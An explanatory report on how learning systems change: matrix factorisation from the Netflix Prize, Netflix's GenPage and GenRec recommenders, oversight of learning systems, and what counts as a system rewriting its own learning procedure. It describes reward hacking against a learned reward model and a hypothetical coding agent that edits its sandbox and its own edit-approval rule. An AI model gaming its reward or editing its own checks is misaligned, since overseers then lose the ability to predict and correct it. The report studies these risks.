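# Learning systems that adjust their parameters and learning systems that rewrite how they learn

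## The parts of a learning system, shown on a film-rating predictor

Most machine-learning systems learn by adjusting the numbers inside a model, following a procedure that people wrote and that training doesn't change. Some also change the procedure: the formula for adjusting the numbers, the design of the model, the measure of success, or the test used to decide which changes to keep.

The 1978 encyclopedia article *Models of Learning Systems* defines a learning system as anything that uses information from one interaction with its environment to perform better in later ones. It sorts these systems by what they alter: stored assertions, parameters in an equation, or whole structures of symbols.

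A program that predicts film ratings is small enough to show every part at once. The best-known programs of this kind came out of the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), who led the contest for much of its run, describe it in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, which about 500,000 anonymous customers had given to more than 17,000 films. It withheld about 3 million other ratings and scored each team's predictions against them. The score was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Cinematch scored 0.9514, and the prize required 0.8563 or lower.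 A program that guesses each film's average rating and ignores the customer scores about 1.05, so several years of engineering at Netflix had reduced the error by roughly a tenth of a star.

A seven-person team that included all three of those researchers won the prize in September 2009. A rival team had matched its score but submitted its entry twenty minutes later. Netflix's present system no longer centres on star ratings, but nearly every learning system since has had the same parts as the film-rating predictor.

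Matrix factorisation is the method that made the contest famous. According to University of Edinburgh course notes, a contestant named Simon Funk beat Netflix's program early on with some short, simple C code. In Piatetsky-Shapiro's *Interview with Simon Funk* (2007), Funk explains the idea backwards, starting with a column of numbers, one for each film, and a row of numbers, one for each customer. Multiplying every entry in the column by every entry in the row gives a complete table of films by customers. The task is then to find the column and row whose table comes as close as possible to the real ratings. One pair gives only a crude fit, but adding up the tables from several pairs gives a better one, with several numbers for each film and each customer.

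The real table has 8.5 billion cells, one for each pairing of half a million customers with 17,000 films, and 100 million ratings fill just over 1% of them. The program fits its numbers to the filled cells, then uses those numbers to predict the missing ratings.

### One prediction and one update

The list of numbers for a customer is the user vector, *p*. The list for a film is the film vector, *q*. Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100 numbers per vector as typical, and two are enough here. The prediction is the average of all ratings, μ, plus the product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results:

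prediction = μ + *p* · *q*

Suppose the average rating is 3.5, the user vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the film vector is (0.8, 0.4). The prediction is 3.5 + (1.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 4.5 stars. If the first entry of each vector happened to represent escapism, the 0.8 would mean that the film is fairly escapist, and the 1.0 would mean that the user likes escapist films.

The customer then rates the film, and gives it 5. The error *e* is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. What the program does about the error depends on what it is trying to achieve, which is to make the following sum as small as possible over all the known ratings:

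(rating − prediction)² + λ(|*p*|² + |*q*|²)

Squaring makes a miss of two stars count four times as much as a miss of one. The second term is a penalty on large values, where |*p*|² is the sum of the squares of the entries in *p*, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because some customers have rated very few films. If a customer has three ratings and a vector of fifty numbers, countless choices of those numbers fit the ratings perfectly, but most are useless for predicting a fourth, a failure called overfitting. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a review for statisticians, calls such penalties "mission-critical" once the parameters run into the millions.

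To lower the sum, the program works out in which direction it falls fastest and takes a small step that way. This is gradient descent. Differentiating the sum for one rating with respect to *p* gives −2*eq* + 2λ*p*, and the same with *p* and *q* exchanged for the film. Stepping in the opposite direction, and folding the factor of 2 into the step size γ (gamma), gives the two formulas that Koren and colleagues print:

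new *p* = *p* + γ(*e* × *q* − λ × *p*)

new *q* = *q* + γ(*e* × *p* − λ × *q*)

With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.02, the arithmetic for the user vector is

1.0 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 1.0) = 1.038

0.5 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.519

and for the film vector, using the old user vector,

0.8 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 1.0 − 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.848

0.4 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.4) ≈ 0.424

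The new prediction is 3.5 + (1.038 × 0.848) + (0.519 × 0.424), or about 4.60. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the squared error plus the penalty for this rating falls from 0.291 to 0.204.

The update moves the prediction only to 4.60, even though the actual rating is 5, because the same film vector is also used to predict the ratings of everyone else who rated the film, and some of them gave it one star. Long steps also overshoot. With a step size of 1, the same update would take the prediction to about 5.7, above the top of the scale. So the program takes a short step, moves to the next rating, and goes through the whole set repeatedly until the vectors settle.

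### What the update changed and what it left alone

The update changed four numbers. It did not change the formulas used to update them, the step size, the length of the vectors or the definition of the sum that the program is meant to lower. The average, 3.5, also stayed the same because this program computes it once, before training starts. Machine learning has standard names for these parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the film-rating predictor | Did the update change it? |
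|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (or weights) | The numbers inside a model that training adjusts | The entries of the user and film vectors | Yes, four of them |
| Update rule | The formula that turns an error or reward into a change of the parameters | The two gradient formulas | No |
| Objective | The quantity that training tries to raise or lower | Squared error plus penalty | No |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that ordinary training does not adjust | Step size 0.1, penalty 0.02, vector length 2 | No |
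| Architecture | The form of the model: which parameters exist and how they combine into an output | Average plus the product of two vectors | No |

The *learning procedure* is everything that turns data into parameters: the update rule, the objective, the hyperparameters, the architecture and the choice of training data. Some items could go in two rows. Vector length, for example, is a hyperparameter because a person sets it, like the step size, but it is also part of the architecture because it determines how many parameters the model has. The choice of row matters little, since vector length belongs to the learning procedure either way.

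The update rule can change while the objective stays the same, though the two are easy to confuse because the rule is usually derived from the objective. Koren and colleagues describe another way to lower exactly the same sum, called alternating least squares. It holds all the film vectors fixed and solves directly for the best user vectors, then holds the user vectors fixed and solves for the film vectors, and keeps alternating. This method has no gradient step and no step size, so switching to it would change the update rule but not the objective. The order of updates is also part of the rule, and someone has to choose it, even though the choice hardly matters in practice. If the program updated the user vector first and then used the new user vector to update the film vector, the film's first entry would be 0.850 instead of 0.848.

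The objective can change while the rest of the system stays much the same. Some ratings deserve less trust than others, such as those given after a heavy advertising campaign or by people trying to skew a film's score. Koren and colleagues therefore multiply each squared error by a confidence value, so that a doubtful rating affects the vectors less.

Contestants mostly found good hyperparameter values by trial and error. Green (2007), who blogged about his attempts at the prize, reports that contestants on the forums had more or less settled on 0.015 for the penalty. Without any penalty, his error on ratings held out of training began to rise after the program had fitted only a few of the vector entries. With a penalty of 0.015, the program did slightly worse on the ratings it trained on and better on the ones it had not seen, which is the intended effect. A more systematic way to choose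 a value is cross-validation, which means training on part of the data with several candidate values and keeping the one that does best on the rest.

Most of the effort in the contest went into architecture. The plain model has to distort its vectors to account for customers who rate harshly or films that nearly everyone likes. So Koren and colleagues added one number for each customer and one for each film. In their example, the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated half a star above average, and a critical customer named Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average, so the estimate of his rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before the vectors are used. They then added information about which films a customer had chosen to rate, and later let the customer's numbers change over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Each addition lowered the error, as did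 longer vectors. Their winning entries for the yearly progress prizes blended more than a hundred sets of predictions.

People made these improvements, not the training runs. They thought of changes, wrote the code, looked at the error on held-out ratings and kept what helped. *Models of Learning Systems* describes a learning system as working inside a "world model", a fixed framework that includes its methods and its standard of performance. The system cannot alter that framework, but its designer can. The designer watches the system perform, criticises it and makes changes, so the designer's own work is structured like a learning system one level up. Later researchers have partly handed this level over to programs.

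### Why the authors can still be surprised

Funk's program was short, and anyone who could read C could follow all of it. But even the person who wrote such a program could be unable to say what it would predict for a given customer, because the code only describes how to compute the vectors from the ratings. With fifty entries per vector, half a million customers and 17,000 films need about 26 million parameters, and the program learns all of them from the ratings.

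Nobody chose what the entries mean either. Swapping the first and second entries in every customer and film vector changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so nothing in the learning procedure makes the first entry stand for comedy or anything else. Koren and colleagues write that the factors may be obvious, such as comedy against drama, or "completely uninterpretable". When they plotted films by the two most important factors in the Netflix data, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. The program had received no genre labels, and people came up with these descriptions afterwards by looking at the graph. *Annie Hall* was next to *Citizen Kane* on the graph, though few film critics would group them together, and it took a third factor to separate them.

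The parameters are also coupled, so one customer's rating can change the prediction for another. For a second, unrelated customer with the vector (−1.0, 0.2), the update above lowers the predicted rating of the same film from 2.78 stars to 2.74. The first customer's five-star rating has this effect because both predictions use the film vector. Each pass through the data makes 100 million such updates. The final parameter values can also depend on the starting values, because the objective is not convex, meaning roughly that it has no single valley that every downhill path reaches.

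Contestants ran into this constantly. *If You Liked This, Sure to Love That* (Thompson, 2008) describes Len Bertoni, a semi-retired computer scientist near Pittsburgh who was deeply frustrated by the 2004 comedy *Napoleon Dynamite*. According to a passage from the article quoted in B12 Partners' *The Napoleon Dynamite Problem*, Bertoni's program was usually within 0.8 of a star on ordinary hits but was off by 1.2 on average on *Napoleon Dynamite*. Ratings of the film were disproportionately ones and fives. If they had split evenly between the two, the safest single guess would have been three stars, which would have been wrong by two stars for every customer. To do better, a program has to find something in people's other ratings that separates those who love the film from those who hate it, and those ratings evidently contained little that did.

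That failure can be explained, but The Playlist, a film site, picked out a stranger case from the same article. One contestant's program had linked *Joan of Arc*, a 2004 wrestling show, Dickens's *Bleak House* and the comedy *It Had to Be You*, and he could not say why. The link may be an accident, since 17,000 films form around 145 million possible pairs and some will look related by chance. But although he wrote the program, he could not tell an accident from a real pattern in taste any better than anyone else, and would have had to investigate it as an outsider would.

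Whatever ratings come in, the update can still change only the entries in the vectors. The program will not start using customers' ages, which it has never received, or minimising a different quantity. Its programmers know which things can change and by what formula, even though they cannot foresee the values of the parameters.

### Oversight

*Oversight* of a learning system means people's ability to predict, inspect, test, correct and stop it. Predicting it means saying in advance how it will behave or in what ways it may change. Inspecting it means reading and understanding its procedure and parameters. Testing it means running it, both before and after it goes into use, on cases where people can judge the result. Correcting it means changing its data, parameters or procedure so that a fault goes away and doesn't return. Stopping it means halting the learning or taking the system out of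 service. Each of these abilities is a matter of degree, and a system can be easy to oversee in one respect and hard in another.

Learning is easy to stop in the film-rating predictor because the part that makes predictions runs without the part that learns, so its owners can freeze the vectors and keep using it. Testing is nearly as easy with 3 million ratings held in reserve. Correction takes more work. If somebody has planted a thousand fake ratings, those ratings have already affected the vectors of honest customers and unrelated films, and the clean remedy is to delete the fakes and train again from the start. The learning procedure is easy to inspect, but a printout of all 26 million parameters explains very little. The owners know exactly what kind of change the next rating can cause, but they have to run the program to find out how large it will be.

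## What changes and what stays fixed in Netflix's recommender

About ten years ago Netflix still built its recommendations on matrix factorisation, the method behind the film-rating predictor. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much engagement would fall if Netflix returned to it. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million users in the United States and used it to simulate other recommenders. In the simulations, switching to matrix factorisation lowered engagement by 4%, switching to a plain popularity ranking by 12% and switching to random recommendations by 16%. They also checked the model against a randomised experiment on which titles people watch in place of others.

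In June 2026 Netflix researchers described a system that departs much further from the old design. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a single transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that generates a member's whole homepage. Netflix has traditionally assembled the page with a chain of specialised models, some for titles and others for rows. The version Netflix tested on its members has about 200 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the film-rating predictor.

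A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In GenPage, most tokens stand for things in the Netflix product. Each film or show is one token, and so is each row, such as "Korean TV Shows". A past viewing takes four tokens: the title, the type of action, how long ago it happened and how long it lasted. An English sentence with the same information would take 16 tokens in GPT-5's vocabulary. The prompt consists of the member's history, a few profile attributes such as language, and details of the request, such as the device and time of day. The model then extends the sequence with a row, the first few titles in that row, and so on down the page. To save time, it fills in the rest of each row in a single pass.

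That input doesn't identify the member by name or number, so GenPage, unlike the film-rating predictor, has no separate vector for each customer. All its information about a particular member is in the prompt, and all members share the same parameters.

### One evening on the homepage

Netflix often generates the homepage a few rows at a time. Suppose a member plays the trailer of a Korean thriller in the first rows, opens its details page, and then scrolls down. To generate the next few rows, the system appends to its prompt the rows it has already generated and her latest actions on them. The new rows may now contain more thrillers. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to events in its input while its parameters, 200 million in this case, stay the same.

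In the live test, Wang and colleagues found that such actions quickly influenced the next recommendations and that the influence faded after a day or two. The tokens for past actions include their age, and training, rather than a hand-written rule, had produced parameters that give recent actions more influence.

Netflix also personalises the picture shown for each title. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that a separate system chooses these pictures once a day for the roughly 500 titles each profile is most likely to see. For the rest, it uses the picture that is most successful overall. The member's interest in thrillers can therefore change within minutes which titles appear, but it can't change their homepage artwork until the next daily calculation.

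### How viewing becomes a training signal

Netflix also records what she did that evening for training. Its internal reward system, a set of formulas and models, turns each member's reaction to each title on the page into a single number. A series she watches in one night gets a higher reward than a film she watches for ten minutes, and a title she saw and abandoned gets a negative reward. A row's reward combines the rewards of the titles in it.

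GenPage's main training method, *weighted binary classification*, splits each reward into two parts. The sign becomes a label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the size becomes a weight. For each possible token the model outputs a number called a logit, which a standard formula, *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts into a score *s* between 0 and 1. The loss for one example is

−weight × log(*s*) if the label is 1

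−weight × log(1 − *s*) if the label is 0

Differentiating this with respect to the logit and stepping in the opposite direction, as the film-rating predictor does, moves the logit in proportion to

weight × (label − *s*)

The term in brackets has the same role as the error *e* in the rating update. Wang and colleagues give no reward values, so suppose that binge-watching is worth 3, ten minutes of a film 0.5 and abandonment −1, and that the current score is 0.6. Binge-watching then pushes the logit up by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, ten minutes pushes it up by 0.2, and abandonment pushes it down by 0.6. Training passes these pushes back through the network and changes the shared parameters, which also affects other titles and members.

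The score settles where the upward and downward pushes cancel, rather than at the average reward. If half of a group of similar members binge-watch a show and half abandon it, the average reward is 1, but the score settles at 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. A film that everyone watches for ten minutes has an average reward of only 0.5, but nothing pushes its score down, so it climbs towards 1 and ends up above the show's score.

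For every title and row that a member saw, Netflix also draws some random tokens, called random negatives, and trains the model as if they had failed. A rarely shown title comes up far more often as a random negative than as a success, which keeps the model from confidently recommending it because of a few noisy results. Engineers choose how much weight random negatives carry, and that choice can reverse the order in the example. If the negatives carry a total weight of 0.5 for each time a title is shown, the film's score settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 and the show's at 1.5/(2 + 0.5) = 0.60.

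Some reactions arrive too late for this process. A member may watch a few minutes of a show and finish it several weeks later. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a post on the company's technical blog, explains that waiting for such feedback would leave the recommender out of date, especially on new titles. Netflix therefore trains another model to predict the missing reactions from the ones it already has, and calculates the reward from the observed and predicted reactions together.

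### Daily training and full retraining

Each day, Netflix loads the previous day's checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, and continues the weighted training from there. It trains on the latest day's pages mixed with a sample of older ones. Netflix includes the older pages to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data alone overwrites what the model learned before.

The daily update also extends the vocabulary, because each new title needs its own token. That token starts with the values of a generic "fallback" token. During training, the system occasionally replaces a known title with the fallback token, so the model learns to handle titles it has never seen. The model also receives a description of each title computed from its synopsis, cast, transcript and video, which is available before anyone has watched the title. The daily update therefore changes the architecture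 slightly, by adding parameters according to a rule that engineers wrote in advance.

Training a large transformer from scratch every day would cost too much, so Netflix does this less often, at an interval that Wang and colleagues describe only as tunable. The full run uses data from a broad historical window and has two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token of homepages that members responded to well, which is called *pretraining*, and then goes through the weighted training described above. Without pretraining, the model ranked a title that a member disliked above one that she liked about 9% of the time, instead of 8%. But pretraining mostly teaches the model to imitate whatever system produced the homepages. Once GenPage produces many of them, repeated pretraining on its own output could make it degenerate, which is one reason for the second stage.

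A model can go stale quickly between full runs. The clearest numbers come from GenRec, a separate Netflix system that ranks titles with a language model. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (August 2026), in *GenRec*, train it in two phases. Phase 1, which Netflix repeats infrequently, adapts an open-source language model to Netflix's catalogue and viewing data. Phase 2, which happens much more often, trains the resulting model specifically for ranking. The researchers scored each ranking by the position of the title that the member went on to choose: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Phase 2 improved this measure by roughly 35–50% when the Phase 1 model was fresh, and by about 80% when it was two weeks old.

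Li and colleagues attribute the growing gap partly to the value of training for the specific task and partly to the base falling behind as popularity and members' interests shifted, so it doesn't mean that the ranker had become nearly twice as good at its job. If the ranker's quality had held steady, the base would have lost between a sixth and a quarter of its quality in two weeks. Netflix could freeze a model like this as easily as the owners of the film-rating predictor could freeze theirs, but the recommendations would soon get worse.

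### The reinforcement-learning variant

Weighted classification treats each title and row as a separate example, but the value of a page also depends on how they combine. Ten good crime dramas in a row may serve a member worse than a mixture, and a "Continue Watching" row near the top tends to stop people from browsing further. Wang and colleagues therefore also train a version of GenPage with reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of whole pages according to their reward.

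The reward system can only score pages that a member has seen. Reinforcement learning involves trying pages that nobody has seen, so the researchers trained a second transformer, the *reward model*, to predict a page's total reward. For each prompt, the algorithm generates several pages, compares their predicted rewards, and makes the higher-scoring pages more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Hand-written rules also affect the reward, for instance by discouraging pages that put commercially important rows too low.

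The danger is *reward hacking*: training can find pages that the reward model rates highly and that members wouldn't like. The reward model learned from pages that the existing system produced, so its predictions are most reliable for similar pages. The researchers limit the problem by subtracting a penalty:

predicted page reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the pretrained model. It is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over pages that the new model generates. A page that has become a hundred times more likely contributes a log ratio of about 4.6. The constant β sets how much predicted reward the model must gain to offset that divergence.

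In offline tests the predicted reward rose steadily, but Wang and colleagues warn that this evidence is largely circular, because the same reward model was used for both training and evaluation. The titles on each page also became more varied, although the objective had no term for variety, and this result is more informative. Whether members would prefer those pages is unknown, since the reinforcement-learning version had not shipped online when the paper appeared. To adopt it, Netflix's engineers would change the objective and the update rule.

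### The live test

Netflix tested the weighted-classification version on members in a 14-day A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares the outcomes. One group had the existing homepage, and five had variants of GenPage that differed in the amount of random negatives and the rules for selecting training pages. All five variants beat the existing system on the engagement measure Netflix uses for launch decisions, though Wang and colleagues do not define that measure. The best variant gained 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%, p < 0.001), and the time needed to serve a page fell by 20%.

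The researchers call the quarter-percent gain one of the largest from an algorithm in recent years. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core online measure by 0.006%, which Netflix also counted as a success. The five GenPage variants had similar results, which suggests that its gain doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

In the test, GenPage chose from lists of rows and titles that the existing production system had prepared, and those lists helped enforce rules about which titles were eligible. The test therefore doesn't show that GenPage can work without that system. Wang and colleagues also don't claim that Netflix has since moved every member to GenPage.

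The researchers also found unintended shifts in the balance between new and established titles, between television and film, and between higher- and lower-quality viewing. They suspect that GenPage personalises more sharply than the old system and so exposes faults in parts it inherited, including the reward system. They plan to investigate those parts and adjust them where necessary, so a change people made to the architecture has given them a reason to revisit the objective.

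### What people set

| Part | In GenPage | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | History, profile, request and rows already on the page | Each new request |
| Parameters | About 200 million numbers | Daily training and periodic full retraining |
| Objective | Weighted classification of rewards | Engineers |
| Update rule | Some form of gradient descent | Engineers |
| Architecture | A transformer | Engineers, apart from the automatic additions for new titles and rows |
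| Hyperparameters and schedule | Model size, amount of random negatives, interval between full runs | Engineers |
| Business rules | Which tokens the model may use at each position | Netflix staff |

The business rules work outside training. Before the model picks each token, the system blocks every token that would break a rule. For example, a comedy row can contain only comedies, and if Netflix wants popular games in the second row, the system blocks everything else at that position. Training could make a model likely to follow such a rule, but blocking ensures that it does, whatever its parameters are. Staff can also change the rule without retraining the model.

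Engineers also decide what goes into the prompt, and these choices have mattered more than the size of the model. Enlarging GenPage from 120 million to 900 million parameters lowered its loss by about 1.3%, while successive improvements to the prompt lowered it by about 6.9% in total. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of experiments, but in several cases a single addition to the prompt lowered the loss more than the entire increase in size did.

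The reward system has the most influence over what Netflix's recommenders learn to do, and Pan and colleagues describe how people tune it. The company would ideally reward whatever keeps members subscribed, but that is impractical to optimise directly, so it uses a *proxy reward*, calculated from reactions such as playing, finishing and giving a thumbs-up. Rewarding clicks alone would be simple but could teach the system to promote clickbait. To improve the proxy, the team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour reflects lasting satisfaction, writes a new reward function, trains a new recommender on it and runs an A/B test. The engineers do the same job as the designer in the 1978 encyclopedia article.

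The A/B test is necessary because a recommender can earn more of the proxy reward while members become no happier, or even less happy. Pan and colleagues say that a new architecture or input often does well on recorded data but has no effect, or a bad one, on live measures of satisfaction. When this happens, they refine the reward until the improved model also satisfies members better.

Recorded data are also limited to reactions to what Netflix chose to show. The standard model of this problem is a *contextual bandit*, a system that observes a situation, picks one action and gets no information about the reward the alternatives would have produced. Kong and colleagues partly get around this limit in Netflix's artwork selection by giving a small fraction of traffic randomly chosen pictures and recording the probability of each choice. To evaluate a new method, they can take the cases where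 the random picture matches the one the new method would have picked, and divide each reward by that picture's probability. Pictures that were seldom shown then count for more, and the average estimates how the new method would have done. Engineers can therefore discard weak candidates before testing them on live traffic.

Programs already calculate parts of the objective. Li and colleagues use reward models that learned from past data which kinds of viewing are associated with members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. For the artwork system, Kong and colleagues combined data from five picture sizes, some of which members see much more often than others. They weighted each example by the long-term reward score for the type of reaction, so that there was "no weight set by hand". People still chose the formula and decided what the reward models should predict. Some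 of their aims are commercial, and GenRec's rewards also shift attention between films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business goals.

### Signs of automation

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published evidence that Netflix lets automated tuning or AI agents change its recommender's learning procedure. YouTube's *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes AI agents that edit its recommender's optimiser, architecture and reward.

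Netflix may do more than it publishes. GenRec's total loss is a weighted sum of a ranking loss, a language loss and some smaller terms. Li and colleagues write that these weights can be tuned "through offline experiments", and a simple program could do that tuning as well as a person could. The company has evidently considered automating the reward too, since an unofficial summary of the 2024 blog post, thenote.app's *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, lists automatic learning of the proxy reward among the questions the team had left open.

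Netflix uses AI agents for other engineering work. *Netflix AI Platform* (Maknikar, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, lists a platform for agents alongside the company's tools for training models. *The Autonomous Performance Agent* (Neo4j, 2026), the announcement of a talk planned for November, describes a Netflix agent that looks for wasted computing time in live services, traces it to the source code and proposes fixes. That work could make a recommender cheaper to run without changing how it learns.

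Another agent's work is closer to the reward system. InfoQ (2026) reports that Netflix has released an agent that estimates cause and effect from observational data, while people frame the questions and evaluate the results. Netflix uses causal methods to estimate, among other things, the value of user actions such as a thumbs-up, according to *Learnings from scaling Causal ML at Netflix* (Alexandre, 2024). A reward function needs such values, so an agent's analysis could influence what the recommender learns to pursue. Netflix has not described using the agent in this way.

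## What counts as rewriting the learning procedure

At Netflix, the two kinds of change are easy to tell apart because training changes the parameters and engineers change nearly everything else. They are harder to tell apart when one program makes both. Alan Turing raised this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, so they already cover everything it will do after it has learned. It is therefore hard to see how learning could change the rules.

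Turing answered that the complete rules stay the same, and learning changes only lesser rules that hold for a while. He compared the complete rules to the United States Constitution, presumably because Congress passes and repeals laws while the Constitution stays in place. In the film-rating predictor, "predict 4.5 stars for this customer and this film" is a short-lived rule, and the gradient formulas correspond to the Constitution. But the Constitution also has an article on how to amend it, and the comparison doesn't settle whether a machine could also have a rule for changing its complete rules.

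### A definition

*Models of Learning Systems* gives an early account of rewriting the learning procedure, in which a second learning system, placed above the first, can take over the designer's job of altering the first system's world model. Its example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program's lower layer scored a board position by multiplying each of several features by a coefficient and adding the results. It adjusted the coefficients until the move that experts recommended scored highest. The upper layer examined how well the lower one was learning and replaced features that weren't useful with others from a list.

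The choice of features is part of the architecture, so the upper layer changed the lower layer's learning procedure. It could not invent features that were not on the list or change its standard for judging which features were useful. A third layer could in principle do both. The designer still judges the top layer, however many layers there are.

This suggests a definition. Write θ for the parameters and P for the learning procedure. Ordinary training is

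new θ = P(θ, data)

with the same P every time. A system *rewrites its learning procedure* if it also contains a process R that computes

new P = R(P, results)

and then trains under the new P. Here "results" means evidence of how well P has been learning, such as the error on held-out data.

The word "results" excludes some changes that look like rewriting. Netflix's daily update adds tokens for new titles to GenPage, but it would add the same tokens regardless of how well the model had learned. Because of the word "contains", whether a system rewrites its learning procedure depends on where its boundary lies. Netflix as a company contains an R, in the form of its engineers, but GenPage doesn't, because in this report the engineers are outside the system.

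### The parts that can change

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides self-modification into five "axes". One of its examples is an AI coding agent that could change on every axis.

| Axis | What changes | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The update rule, schedule or stopping rule | It stops writing programs in one go and starts to write, test and repair them in a loop |
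| Representational | The functions that the system can represent | It adds a store of code templates |
| Architectural | How the parts connect and pass information | It adds a planner or a verifier |
| Substrate | The computing machinery and memory | It changes the sandbox in which its code runs |
| Metacognitive | The filter that chooses and approves edits | It revises the rule for which edits are worth trying |

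Parameter change is outside all five. Another of their examples shows why. A program sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative:

*w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + …

Fitting the *w*'s to data is ordinary learning. Switching from gradient descent to another fitting method is an algorithmic change, because the program then searches the same set of polynomials in a different way. The program could also add a term. With only *w*₀ and *w*₁, the polynomial is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so training cannot put the middle of the range in one class and both ends in the other. Adding *w*₂ is a representational change because it makes that classification possible.

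The axes overlap. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that architecture matters to their theory only by determining which functions can be represented, but they keep it separate because it is often what engineers change. Some hyperparameters, such as step size, are algorithmic, while others, such as a network's depth and width, are representational.

The analysis has no separate axis for the objective because it starts by fixing the loss. For Netflix, that would leave out the reward system. The analysis also has no axis for the choice of training data, but both the objective and the choice of data are part of the learning procedure. The substrate is not part of it, because moving a program from one ordinary computer to another does not change what it can learn, although a machine with too little memory can make learning impossible.

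### The fixed-interpreter objection

Turing's puzzle can be turned into an argument that nothing ever rewrites its own learning procedure:

1. A program that rewrites itself needs something to run it, such as a Python interpreter or a processor, and the program does not change how that works.
2. The original program and the interpreter together determine what the system will do for every possible history of inputs, including any random numbers it draws.
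3. Whatever determines this for every possible history is the system's real learning procedure.
4. It never changes, so no system rewrites its learning procedure.

The first two premises are hard to deny. A system could order new processors and move itself onto them, but it would still run on something. Wang, Dorchen and Jin themselves accept a version of the argument. In their view, a program that switches from gradient descent to Newton's method when some condition holds is still one learning algorithm, because it defines "a single map from histories to actions or updates".

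The problem is the third premise. If only the complete description counts, then the film-rating predictor has never learned anything, because its code and interpreter also determine its prediction for every possible history of ratings, including the 4.60 it predicted after that particular rating. Anyone who says the predictor has learned something about a customer has chosen a level of description at which the code is fixed and the vectors change. It is equally legitimate to choose a level at which the interpreter is fixed and the training code changes.

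The problem with this reply is that if the level is a free choice, someone can call the training code a "parameter" of the Python interpreter. An agent that rewrites the code would then only be adjusting parameters. So the distinction needs a criterion that doesn't depend on the choice of words. The best candidate is the set of learning procedures the system can reach, together with what people knew about that set beforehand.

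The film-rating predictor can reach exactly one learning procedure. Suppose Samuel's list had 30 features, with 10 in use at a time. His program could reach about 30 million procedures, but all of them would be weighted sums of features he had picked. An agent that is free to write Python can reach any program that fits in memory. People can label that set "all Python programs", but they can infer almost nothing from the label about what the agent will produce. A boundary is more useful the more people can say about every procedure inside it, so the distinction between the two kinds of learner is a matter of degree.

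Wang, Dorchen and Jin define the reachable set more narrowly, as only the states that a system's own rule for accepting changes can lead it to. Their theorem about when learning remains possible depends on the size of that set. In the polynomial example, a rule that accepts any better fit to the data can keep adding terms indefinitely, each of which looks like an improvement when it is added. A cap on the number of terms prevents this. Ordinary hyperparameter search has a similar protection because people fix the list of candidates in advance, but it loses that protection when the system can extend the list.

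### Three questions

To place a system, it helps to ask:

1. Which parts can change? The answer gives the outer limits of what the system can become.
2. What makes the change? If a fixed formula does, people can calculate the change from the data. If a search or a language model does, they usually have to run it and see.
3. Who set the selection rule, the test that decides which changes to keep? If people set it, they at least know what all the surviving changes have in common. If the system can edit the test, they may not know even that.

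A step-size schedule is part of a fixed learning procedure, even though it changes a hyperparameter during training. Suppose the film-rating predictor's step size starts at 0.1 and halves after every ten passes through the data. Anyone can write out the whole sequence (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on) before the first rating arrives, because it depends on the number of passes and not on results.

A common variant halves the step size whenever the error on held-out ratings stops falling. This meets the definition, because results now determine when a hyperparameter changes. But it is about the weakest possible case, since the program can only reduce its step size and a person wrote the rule that triggers the change.

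Adam is harder. It is an optimiser, a ready-made update rule, that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014 and that people now use to train many neural networks. For each parameter it keeps two running averages: *m*, the average of recent slopes of the objective, and *v*, the average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

new parameter = old parameter − γ × *m*/√*v*

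If the slope is 10 at every step for one parameter and 0.1 at every step for another, *m*/√*v* is 10/10 = 1 for the first and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the second, so both move by γ. Plain gradient descent would move the first a hundred times as far as the second. If a slope alternates between +1 and −1, the values nearly cancel in *m* but not in *v*, and with the usual settings the parameter moves by only about a twentieth of γ.

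Adam belongs with the ordinary learners, even though it effectively gives every parameter its own step size and keeps revising it during training. Its running averages change, but the formula that uses them to turn slopes into steps is the same on the millionth update as on the first. Adam also has no selection rule, because it doesn't compare how well the network learns with the old and new step sizes. In meta-learning, an outer loop does make that kind of comparison.

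### Language models that edit weights directly

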